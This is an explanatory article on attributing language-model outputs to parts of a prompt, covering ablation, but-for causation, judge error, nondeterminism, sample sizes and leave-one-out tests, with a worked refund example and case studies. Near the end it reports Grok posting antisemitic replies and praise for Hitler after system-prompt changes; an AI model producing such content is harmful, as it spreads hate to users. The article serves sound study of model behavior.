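# Attributing a language model's output to individual parts of the prompt

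## What it means for part of a prompt to cause an output

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt, which usually contains far more than the user's question. In a customer-service assistant, the prompt includes the company's standing instructions, documents retrieved by a search system, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model can call, and perhaps a few worked examples. The model processes all of this together. When the output is unexpected, such as a refund the company never meant to offer, someone has to find out which part of the prompt was responsible, a task called prompt attribution.

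Whether part of a prompt caused an output is easier to test by experiment than most causal questions. Anyone with access to a language model can edit its prompt and run it again thousands of times, and as long as the system keeps no memory between runs, earlier runs do not affect later ones. A doctor, by contrast, cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it from the same starting point. Deciding what to compare, and what a difference would prove, is harder. The vocabulary for those decisions comes mainly from the statistics of experiments and from law.

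### Outputs as probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, a paper on tracing responses back to the passages behind them, express the probability of a whole response as the product of these steps. For a context C, a query Q and a response R with tokens r₁ to rₙ:

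p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

One prompt can therefore produce many different outputs, and a causal claim can concern either a rate or a single event. "The policy line makes refunds more common" is a claim about a rate, which can be settled by comparing a batch of runs with the line to a batch without it. "This customer got a refund on Tuesday because of the policy line" is a claim about one event, and the rates can't settle it because a few customers get refunds without the line too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) formalizes the single-event question for an AI agent that turns a user's request into actions in the outside world. Given one recorded episode (the prompt, the action, the feedback from the environment and the agent's final report), the task is to estimate the report that the user would have received from a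 different prompt under the same conditions. Keeping those conditions fixed, including any randomness, requires separate methods.

### Factors, levels and outcomes

In the statistics of experiments, the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a factor, roughly, as an input that an investigator manipulates to cause a change in the output. A prompt factor is any feature of the prompt that can be present, absent or varied, such as a sentence, a document, a stated goal, a tool or a tone. *Green Shielding* (2026), a study of how variation in prompts affects model behavior, sorts its factors into content (what information the prompt introduces or emphasizes), format (how it structures the request) and tone (its emotional or interpersonal framing). The study left out factors that exist only when another feature does, such as how confidently a user states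 a mistaken belief, which cannot vary in a prompt that contains no mistaken belief. After a pilot, it also dropped some factors that had seemed plausible but were hard to isolate or had weak effects.

A level is one of the values that a factor can take. A warning that is either in the prompt or not has two levels, while a tone might have three, such as friendly, neutral and hostile. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) divides a prompt into slots, which are the factors, and gives each slot a list of alternative texts, which are the levels. Each prompt contains one text from each list. The number of distinct prompts is the product of the lengths of the lists, so three slots with two texts each give 8 prompts, and ten such slots give 1,024.

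The outcome is the property of the output that needs explaining. It can be an exact text, an action such as issuing a refund, or a label that a judge assigns, such as "polite".

Ablation means removing a factor from the prompt and measuring the change in the outcome. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the part of a prompt that most affects their own answers, includes an example about a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother half as many, and the model is asked how many hours they will need to finish it together. The model gave the correct answer, one, in all five runs on the full prompt. The researchers then removed each of three components separately and ran the model five times on each shortened prompt. Removing the requirement to answer in hours changed all five answers, mostly to 60, the number of minutes.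 Removing the puzzle's size and the working rates together changed one answer, and removing the remaining component changed none.

In the second of those results, the size and the rates hardly matter by this measure, although nobody can work out the answer without them. When they were missing, the model had no arithmetic to do and fell back on small, generic numbers of hours, such as 1. The comparison checks only whether the final answer stayed the same, so it can't distinguish a guessed 1 from a calculated 1. There were also only five runs, so a change rate of 0.20 means that one answer changed.

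A counterfactual test compares the outcome under the actual prompt with the outcome under a prompt in which one factor is changed. For example, replacing "the customer is angry" with "the customer is calm" tests the effect of the customer's mood. Ablation is the special case in which the factor is removed.

When several factors affect an outcome, the main effect of one is its effect averaged over the combinations of the others. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Data on spring manufacturing in the NIST handbook illustrate both terms. When the quench temperature was low, a hotter oven raised the share of acceptable springs from 64% to 77%, a gain of 13 percentage points. When the quench temperature was high, the same change raised the share from 55.5% to 88.5%, a gain of 33 points. The main effect of oven temperature is the average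 of the two gains, 23 points, and the difference between them shows that the two temperatures interact. Parts of a prompt can interact too. For example, an instruction to be brief may shorten most answers sharply but do almost nothing when another line requires a full derivation.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, which lawyers have long used, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2020 employment discrimination opinion, *Bostock v. Clayton County*, describes the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." Applied to a prompt, this is a counterfactual test in which one factor is changed. Because outputs vary from run to run, the test usually compares how often an output occurs with and without the change.

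An event can have several but-for causes. In the court's example, one driver runs a red light, another fails to signal a turn, and the collision would not have happened without both mistakes. Both are but-for causes, so finding one does not rule out the other, and there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them. The court also distinguishes the but-for standard from stricter wordings that Congress has used elsewhere, such as "solely" or "primarily because of", and from a looser one that requires only that a trait was a "motivating factor" in the decision. People who ask whether an instruction "caused" an output can mean any of these, but a single ablation tests only for but-for causation.

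A well-known gap in the but-for test is that changing one part of the prompt at a time misses causes that can substitute for each other. Suppose that a prompt says "Reply in French" in its first line and again in its last. If either line is deleted, the model still replies in French, so neither line is a but-for cause. If both are deleted, it replies in English. This can easily happen in long prompts, which often repeat an instruction or include the same fact in two documents.

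### Causing a statement and supporting it

Attribution can mean identifying the sources that caused a model to produce a statement or the sources that support it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) named the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution. When an assistant prints a citation under a sentence, it presents a source as support for the sentence, but that source may have had no part in producing it.

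A source corroborates a statement if it contains the statement word for word, paraphrases it, or logically implies it. Corroboration is a relation between two texts, so the same sources would support the statement if a different model had written it. Contribution depends on the model, because it rests on a counterfactual. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data by comparing the model with one trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation because it only requires deleting the source from the context and measuring how much less probable the response becomes.

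Corroborative and contributive attribution can identify different sources. Suppose that a leaflet in the prompt says a warranty excludes batteries, and the model writes that the warranty covers them. No source supports that statement, so a corroborative method may return nothing, while a contributive method would identify the sentence that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar misreading to explain why they chose the contributive question. A sentence can also support an answer without causing it. For example, the prompt may contain "Paris is the capital of France" when the model would have named Paris without it. The answer came from in-weight knowledge, which is information that the model learned in training and can use without finding it in the prompt.

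Contributive attribution also depends on what counts as the same output. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model answers a question about the moon's diameter with "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source changed the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source would count as a contributor, because the original claim no longer follows from the new answer. If the answer became "3,475,000 meters", the source would not count, because the claim is the same. A test for identical wording would flag the source in both cases.

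### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and equifinality

Under the but-for test, a factor is necessary if the outcome does not occur when that factor alone is removed. A factor is sufficient if it produces the outcome without the others. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) applies both ideas to passages in a prompt, with a correct answer as the outcome. A passage is necessary if removing it from the full context makes the answer wrong. It is sufficient if a small, top-ranked subset of the passages that includes it is enough to recover the answer. This second definition is loose because a passage can count as sufficient even if it works only together with the others in its subset.

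The necessity test starts from the full prompt and the sufficiency test from a nearly empty one, and they can disagree. Either of the two "Reply in French" lines is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, whereas the traffic accident required both mistakes, so neither was sufficient. A test of sufficiency also needs a run with none of the factors present, because if the model can answer correctly without a passage, every passage will pass. Since outputs are random, both tests need thresholds for how high a rate counts as yielding the outcome and how low a rate counts as failing to yield it.

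Equifinality means that different combinations of factors lead to the same outcome. The term comes from the study of how animals develop and repair themselves. In *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), the German biologist Driesch applied it to *Tubularia*, a small marine animal that can regrow its head. He cut away one of the two newly formed rings of tentacle buds and found that the animals completed the repair in three different ways. Some finished the remaining ring and later budded the missing part, some dissolved what had formed and began again, and some made two rings out of the remaining one. This was equifinality in a narrow sense, because the animals reached the same end from the same starting point in different ways. Driesch assumed that some unobserved difference, perhaps in age or metabolism, determined which way each animal took.

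*General System Theory* (Von Bertalanffy, 1968) uses equifinality in a broader sense, in which the same final state can arise "from different initial conditions and in different ways." For example, a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, half of a divided egg or two eggs fused together. In a closed system, such as the planets in their orbits, a different starting position gives a different final one. Von Bertalanffy wrote that equifinality had led Driesch to vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life, and replied that any open system that settles into a steady state must show equifinality. Driesch, however, declined to treat equifinality by itself as proof of vitalism.

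Only the two definitions carry over to prompts. Two prompts with different contents can produce the same output, which is the broad sense. A single prompt can also contain two sufficient combinations, in which case the output alone does not show which one the model used.

### A running example

A customer-service assistant can offer refunds. Three factors in its prompt may be present or absent:

- A: the instruction "keep customers happy at any cost"
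- B: a customer's report that the product is defective
- C: a policy line that allows refunds on request

The rest of the prompt stays the same, including the customer's request for a refund. The outcome is whether the assistant offers a refund. The numbers below are invented, and each is the share of runs with that outcome, over enough runs that random variation can be ignored.

| Factors present | Refund rate |
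|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| A | 4% |
| B | 6% |
| C | 90% |
| A and B | 88% |
| A and C | 91% |
| B and C | 92% |
| A, B and C | 95% |

No rate falls between 6% and 88%, so any reasonable threshold gives the same result. C is sufficient, since the assistant nearly always offers a refund when the policy line is in the prompt, whatever else is there. A and B are sufficient together but not separately. The assistant rarely offers a refund if it is told to please the customer but the customer has given no reason for one, or if the customer reports a defect but nothing in the prompt favors generosity. The same refund can therefore come from a rule that permits it or from a complaint combined with pressure to please.

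## Choosing the outcome and measuring the noise

The refund table left out two difficulties. People can disagree about which replies offer a refund, and random variation can distort the rates when there are too few runs. In a real test, an investigator has to choose an outcome first, then measure how much it varies when nothing relevant has changed.

### Four kinds of outcome

The log-probability of the original response is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that exact text. The investigator appends the recorded response to an edited prompt and computes the new value, which takes no sampling. This measure can detect small shifts, including those that leave the most likely answer unchanged. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on prompt-editing experiments, gives an example in which the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 but "yes" remains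 the most likely answer.

Like a test for identical wording, log-probability has the drawback of changing when only the phrasing changes, such as from "We'll refund you" to "We'll send your money back". The method also needs token probabilities, which the providers of some commercial models don't release.

The rate of an action over repeated samples is closer to what most people want to know. Software can log whether the assistant called the refund tool, so nobody has to interpret the text. But each run yields only a yes or no, so detecting a modest change in the rate takes hundreds of runs.

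Many properties, such as politeness, leave no such log entry. For these, investigators often have a second language model, called a judge, label the outputs, and then count the labels. This makes almost any property measurable, but the judge's mistakes add error to the counts.

Comparing responses by meaning avoids treating a change of wording as a change of answer. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) assigns each response a value and compares the values, so that "three" and "3" count as the same answer. This works well for questions with numerical answers, such as how long a trip from Boston to Paris takes. A general similarity score is riskier because a reply that grants a refund and one that refuses it can share a topic and most of their words. The score also doesn't show which reply is more generous, since it measures only the distance between them.

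### Errors by a model used as judge

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of true cases that it labels as cases, and specificity, q₀, is the share of non-cases that it labels as non-cases. If the true rate is θ, the judge will report the rate p, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives as:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

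When q₁ and q₀ are the same under both prompts, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. Suppose that both are 90%, which makes the multiplier 0.8. In the running example, adding the policy line to a prompt with a defect report raises the refund rate from 6% to 92%. The judge would report 14.8% and 83.6%, shrinking an effect of 86 points to about 69. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the equation for the true rate:

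θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here the correction turns 83.6% back into 92%.

Errors that differ between the two prompts are worse, because they can create an apparent effect or reverse a real one. In a worked case from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a system truly improves by 2 percentage points, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for outputs in the new system's style, so the reported result is a decline of 0.25 points. Changing a prompt often changes the style of the output, so the same problem can easily occur in prompt attribution.

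In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) looked for such errors in a real pipeline. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under several prompts, some of which pressed them to commit to an answer. An automatic scorer combining rules with a language model flagged unsupported claims about the invented things. Its overall F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Those rates come from few responses (the 33.3% is 7 out of 21), so part of the spread may be chance.

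Crayton's comparison on matched cases is stronger evidence. By the scorer's ratings, a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. When a separate language model rated the same 300 pairs of responses, the difference was 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8). It was also 2.3 points when a third model rated them. No human rated the responses, so the true difference is unknown, but most of the apparent effect depended on the choice of scorer.

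This can be corrected by having people label a sample of outputs from each condition and estimating the judge's error rates separately for each. Using the same error rates for both can make the problem worse. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions and found that a correction with shared error rates gave a difference in the wrong direction with high confidence, because the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. The same can happen when comparing two prompts.

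### Running the same prompt again

The simplest way to check for noise is to run the unchanged prompt many times. Most variation comes from the random choice of tokens, which is controlled by the temperature setting. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so every run should produce the same text.

In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

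The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all later text depends on that choice. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is especially pronounced in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

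Most users of commercial models can't make that change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes outputs at temperature zero that depend on the batch. The size of the problem varies by system. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at temperature zero gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o mini and less than a tenth of the time for a small Llama model.

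Switching to log-probabilities does not remove this noise. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times on four models and found that token probabilities varied between runs, mainly those between 0.1 and 0.9. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the logarithm of a very small probability can still shift noticeably.

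An investigator should therefore repeat both prompts even at temperature zero. Alternating between them also helps, because a busy period on the server then affects both.

### Rewording as a placebo

Repeated runs do not measure how sensitive a model is to wording. Any edit that changes a factor also changes the wording, which may account for part of the edit's effect. Yang and colleagues tested this with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark. They left out questions in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant, then replaced every gendered term with its opposite. For comparison, they had another model paraphrase one sentence in each question, changing about the same share of tokens.

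In a model with 8 billion parameters, the gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers and the paraphrase changed 14.1%. If the swap had no more effect than the paraphrase, an excess at least this large would appear by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.272). Without the paraphrase for comparison, 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, however, the swap changed 7.4% of the answers and the paraphrase changed 6.0% (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence that the swap has an effect beyond rewording, though the effect is much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

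The paraphrase serves as a placebo, so it has to change as much of the prompt as the real edit does. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A fixed, irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment," is an easier placebo to produce, but adding it changes too little to compare with an edit that rewrites half the prompt.

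They also checked whether repeated sampling alone would be an adequate baseline, using 100 patient descriptions from an earlier study. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect larger than sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase.

Such null results can mislead for two reasons. A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes the baseline too high and hides real effects. Counting changed answers also ignores the direction of the change. If paraphrases shifted answers in no consistent direction while a gender swap always shifted them toward the less serious diagnosis, both could change 14% of the answers, but only the swap would have a systematic effect.

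An overall rate can also stay about the same while individual answers change. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) describes prompts that perform about equally well overall but give very different individual outputs. The baseline should therefore use the same outcome as the main test, either changes in individual answers or changes in the overall rate.

An investigator can measure all the sources of variation together by using several paraphrases of each prompt. Kunievsky and Evans paraphrased each question by translating it through two randomly chosen languages and back into English. They then divided the total variance of the answers into a share due to what the user wanted, a share due to phrasing, and a share that remained even when the prompt was fixed.

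### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that the assistant offers a refund in 50% of runs without a certain line and 60% with it. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical random error, depends on the two rates and on n, the number of runs per condition:

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 100 runs each, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.25 + 0.24) / 100] = 0.07, or 7 points. The usual test requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, about 14 points here, to keep false alarms to 5% when there is no effect. If the true difference were 10 points, the measured difference would pass this test only about 30% of the time.

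The chance of detecting a real effect is the test's power, and a common target is 80%. Reaching it requires the true difference to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, where 0.84 is the allowance for 80% power:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385 runs per condition

Halving the difference between two rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 runs per condition. In the running example, the defect report alone gives a refund rate of 6% and the instruction to please customers gives 4%, and telling them apart would take about 1,860 runs each. Adding the policy line raises the rate from 2% to 90%, which ten runs would usually be enough to notice.

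These figures apply to one fixed customer message. To generalize across customers, the investigator has to sample different messages, and ten runs on each of 40 messages provide less information than one run on each of 400. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that standard errors that account for this grouping can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it. Similarly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

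Running both prompts on the same messages recovers some precision, because differences in difficulty between messages largely cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the gain with a benchmark of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models that solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual significance test. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

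### Odds ratios and percentage points

A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but the first makes a rare event five times as common, while the second makes a common event only slightly more common. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The first rise takes the odds from 0.0101 to 0.0526, an odds ratio of 5.2, while the second has an odds ratio of only 1.17. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) uses this contrast to justify reporting effects on misbehavior as odds ratios. On that scale, rises from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50%, and from 96% to 98% are about the same size, because each roughly doubles the odds.

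Odds ratios suit comparisons between settings with different starting rates. They are easy to misread as ratios of rates, which they are close to only when the outcome is rare. Raising a rate from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9 but the rate by only 1.8.

Percentage points are more useful to a reader who has to make a decision. For a company handling 10,000 requests, both of the 4-point rises mean 400 more refunds. The two scales can diverge widely, as in a study where Yang and colleagues asked a model whether the people described in short biographies were professors or nurses. Making the person female lowered the odds of "professor" by nearly 40%, a clear effect in the expected direction, but it changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because few cases were close enough to the borderline for the shift to change the answer. Reporting the two rates alongside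 the odds ratio lets readers see both the change in percentage points and the change in odds.

### Testing many lines of a prompt

If an investigator tests 40 prompt lines that have no effect, a 5% false-alarm rate will produce two "significant" lines on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 lines would need a p-value below 0.00125. Telling 50% from 60% with 80% power then takes about 810 runs per condition instead of 385. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. Crayton's prompts had false-positive rates from 2.6% to 33.3%, and even the difference between those two extremes was not significant after Holm's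 correction for all 15 pairs of prompts.

Correcting for the number of tests can remove many apparent findings. When Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of race, gender and pain treatment, 13 of 28 comparisons between patient groups passed the 5% threshold, and 5 survived the Bonferroni correction. In 4 of those 5, the matching paraphrase also had a significant effect, so a study that makes this correction still needs a placebo.

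An approach that needs fewer runs is to screen all the lines with a small number of runs each, then retest the few with the largest apparent effects on fresh runs. If three lines reach the second round, the correction there is for three tests, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 510 runs per condition. The effect estimates should come from the second round only, because the lines that stood out in the first did so partly by luck. Screening with few runs will miss some lines with real but modest effects.

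## Removing one part of the prompt

The simplest way to find out what a part of a prompt does is to take it out and run the model again. Leave-one-out does this for every part in turn. Once the investigator has chosen an outcome and measured its noise, the steps are:

1. Divide the prompt into parts.
2. Run the complete prompt enough times to estimate the outcome.
3. Remove one part, leave the rest alone, and run the shortened prompt the same number of times.
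4. Record the difference and put the part back.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining part.

Each part goes back in before the next comes out, so every comparison starts from the same complete prompt. If the removed parts stayed out, the results would depend on the order of removal.

A prompt with n parts needs n + 1 sets of runs. At 385 runs per condition, the number that it takes to tell 50% from 60%, a 40-line prompt needs 15,785 runs. Log-probabilities are far cheaper, since they need only one evaluation for each version of the prompt, or 41 in all. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out effect of part i on a response R, given a query Q and a context C, as:

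log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without part i)

A positive value means that the response becomes less probable when the part is missing.

### How large the parts should be

The removed part can be a word, a sentence or a whole section, and the choice determines what the test measures. Suppose a prompt contains the rule "Do not offer refunds after 30 days." Deleting the sentence removes the rule. Deleting "after 30 days" turns it into a ban on all refunds, and deleting "not" reverses it. Tests of single words can locate an effect precisely, but many of them compare the original prompt with one that has a different meaning or no clear meaning.

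Removing large parts avoids most of these accidents and takes fewer runs. However, if one line in a section makes refunds more common and another makes them less common, removing the whole section may change nothing. A sensible compromise is to start by removing whole sections, then divide the ones that have an effect.

### What to put in the gap

Deleting text also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. This hardly matters for one line, but it can matter for a long document. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two models with everything between the relevant evidence and the question masked, so the tokens stayed in place but the models couldn't attend to them. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens.

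Replacing the removed part with neutral filler can keep the prompt's length constant, but the kind of filler makes a large difference. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model scored 59.1% without filler on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with readable neutral text, 53.9% when the researchers masked that text, and 36.0% with whitespace. The paper attributes the lower score with masking to long gaps between token positions, which models never encounter in training. An investigator who replaced a document with whitespace could easily mistake the effect of the whitespace for the effect of removing the document.

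In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit, replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". In 264 conversations, this raised scores by an average of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, scores still rose by 0.068, so the shorter prompt did not explain the gain.

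Later replies in a conversation may repeat what an earlier one said, so anyone who replaces a reply must also choose whether to regenerate the ones after it. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and had the model regenerate all the later ones. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. Replacing the reply made no difference to the result at 57.6% of the positions they tested, but 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. They made about six replacements per conversation, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of those improvements.

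Placeholders can bias the output too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumor in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumor was still visible. They also tested a language model on medical questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS". Such inputs differ from the training data and can push a model toward one answer regardless of which words are missing. An investigator can check for this by replacing words at random and seeing whether the overall share of each answer shifts. The bias was worse when more of the input was missing, so removing one part at a time should cause less bias than removing many at once.

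An investigator can also replace an instruction with a sentence that requires nothing, instead of deleting it. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026), a study of instructions inside external documents, uses four tests of whether an instruction is necessary. One deletes the instruction, and the other three replace it with a statement that the sentence is only background, an optional suggestion, or a related note that sets no requirement. These replacements preserve the layout but add new meaning. For example, telling a model to treat a sentence as background is itself an instruction. Replacing a defect report with "Defects reported: none" also differs from deleting it, because it adds the claim that the product works.

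Scores from different kinds of removal are therefore not interchangeable, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing scores only when they come from the same kind of removal. Deletion is usually the best default, since people mostly want to know what would happen if they took a line out. For long parts, a second test that replaces the part with readable filler shows whether the change in length contributed to the score.

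### Leave-one-out on the refund table

In the running example, the assistant offers a refund in 95% of runs when the prompt contains the instruction to keep customers happy (A), the defect report (B) and the policy line (C). The first three rows below show the leave-one-out results.

| Removed | Refund rate | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 3 |
| B | 91% | 4 |
| C | 88% | 7 |
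| A, B and C | 2% | 93 |

The three separate drops add up to 14 points, but removing all three parts together lowers the refund rate by 93. The instruction and the defect report together still produce refunds when the policy line is removed, and the policy line still produces them when either of the other two is removed. Small leave-one-out effects therefore show only that the assistant would keep offering refunds if one part were removed and the others stayed, not that the parts are irrelevant. A company that deleted the policy line to stop the refunds would still see them in 88% of runs.

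The small effects are also hard to measure. Telling 95% from 92% with 80% power takes about 1,050 runs per condition, so a study with 100 runs would probably find no significant effect of A.

Investigators can also start with none of the three parts and add one at a time. Adding C, the policy line, raises the rate from 2% to 90%, so its effect is easy to see. Adding A raises the rate only to 4% and adding B only to 6%, so these tests don't reveal the combined effect of A and B. As a safeguard, investigators can run just one more prompt with all the parts that seem unimportant removed at once. If the outcome changes sharply, at least some of those parts matter.

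The same pattern occurs in real prompts. Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2026), in *The Brittle Compass*, tested prompts for analyzing Slovak news about migration. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.973 with the full prompt, 0.960 without the task description, 0.977 without the worked examples, and 0.326 without either. The paper concludes that examples are optional, but for GPT-4.1 this is true only when the task description is present. Without it, the examples raised the score from 0.326 to 0.960. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of 0.01 mean little, but the drop from removing both parts is much too large to dismiss and occurred in all five models tested.

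Single removals may miss such effects more often in larger models, because one omission affects those models less. *PRIME* (2026), a study of prompts for algorithmic reasoning, found that removing the instructions for verifying answers lowered the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters by 24.9 percentage points. A model with 120 billion parameters lost only 8.1 points, its largest loss from any single removal. Removing every component, however, lowered the larger model's accuracy from 96.4% to 57.8%.

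Removing a part may also have no effect because the model was already ignoring it in favor of something else. In the puzzle from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, removing the instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one changed nothing. The model had ignored that instruction in all five runs of the full prompt. When the requirement to answer in hours was removed, one answer was 30 instead of 60, apparently because the model followed the instruction to report a smaller number that time.

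Removing an influential part can make the model rely more on another. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had language models answer 15 survey questions as people with listed attributes, such as country and personal values. When they withheld the attribute that most influenced an answer, the second-ranked attribute took over for 13 of the 15 questions. The drop after removing a part therefore measures only what the model could not replace, which may be much less than the part contributed before.

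### The instructions behind Grok's extremist posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI traced this to an update the previous night that had unexpectedly added old instructions to the system. The update was live for 16 hours. According to the company's statement, reprinted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three lines responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third told it to reply like a human, be engaging and avoid repeating the original post.

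xAI's statement gives a cause for the incident and a method for finding it, but not how many runs xAI made, whether it removed the lines separately or together, or how often extremist replies remained after each removal. If all three lines were necessary, removing any one would have stopped the posts, whereas if each was sufficient, removing one would have changed little and xAI would have had to remove all three. The published account is consistent with both possibilities, and also with a single line being mostly responsible for the posts.

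xAI did single out the line about tone and context, which it said led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful. If so, the effect depended on what users had written, and a test on harmless posts could have missed it. The repair doesn't separate the three lines either, since xAI removed the old code and reworked the whole system.

### Claude Code's system prompt

Anthropic published more detail about a similar search in April 2026. Its programming assistant, Claude Code, has a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. While preparing for Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much, Anthropic added a line to this prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it released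 the change on April 16 after several weeks of testing showed no regression.

Users were already complaining about the quality of Claude Code's work, partly because of a lower default for reasoning effort and a bug that erased earlier reasoning. Several changes had affected different users at different times, so staff could not identify the cause from complaints alone. They removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it on April 20.

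The earlier tests had missed the harm because they measured other things. Tests can easily miss even a large effect this way. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025), an engineering assistant with its full prompt was at least 99.6% reliable on each of three tasks. Removing the constraints from the prompt lowered reliability to 93.6% and 97.0% on two of the tasks, but to 55.6% on the third.

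More evaluations also create more chances for a false alarm, and Anthropic did not say how many it used or how many runs each involved. The drop in a second model makes chance a less likely explanation.

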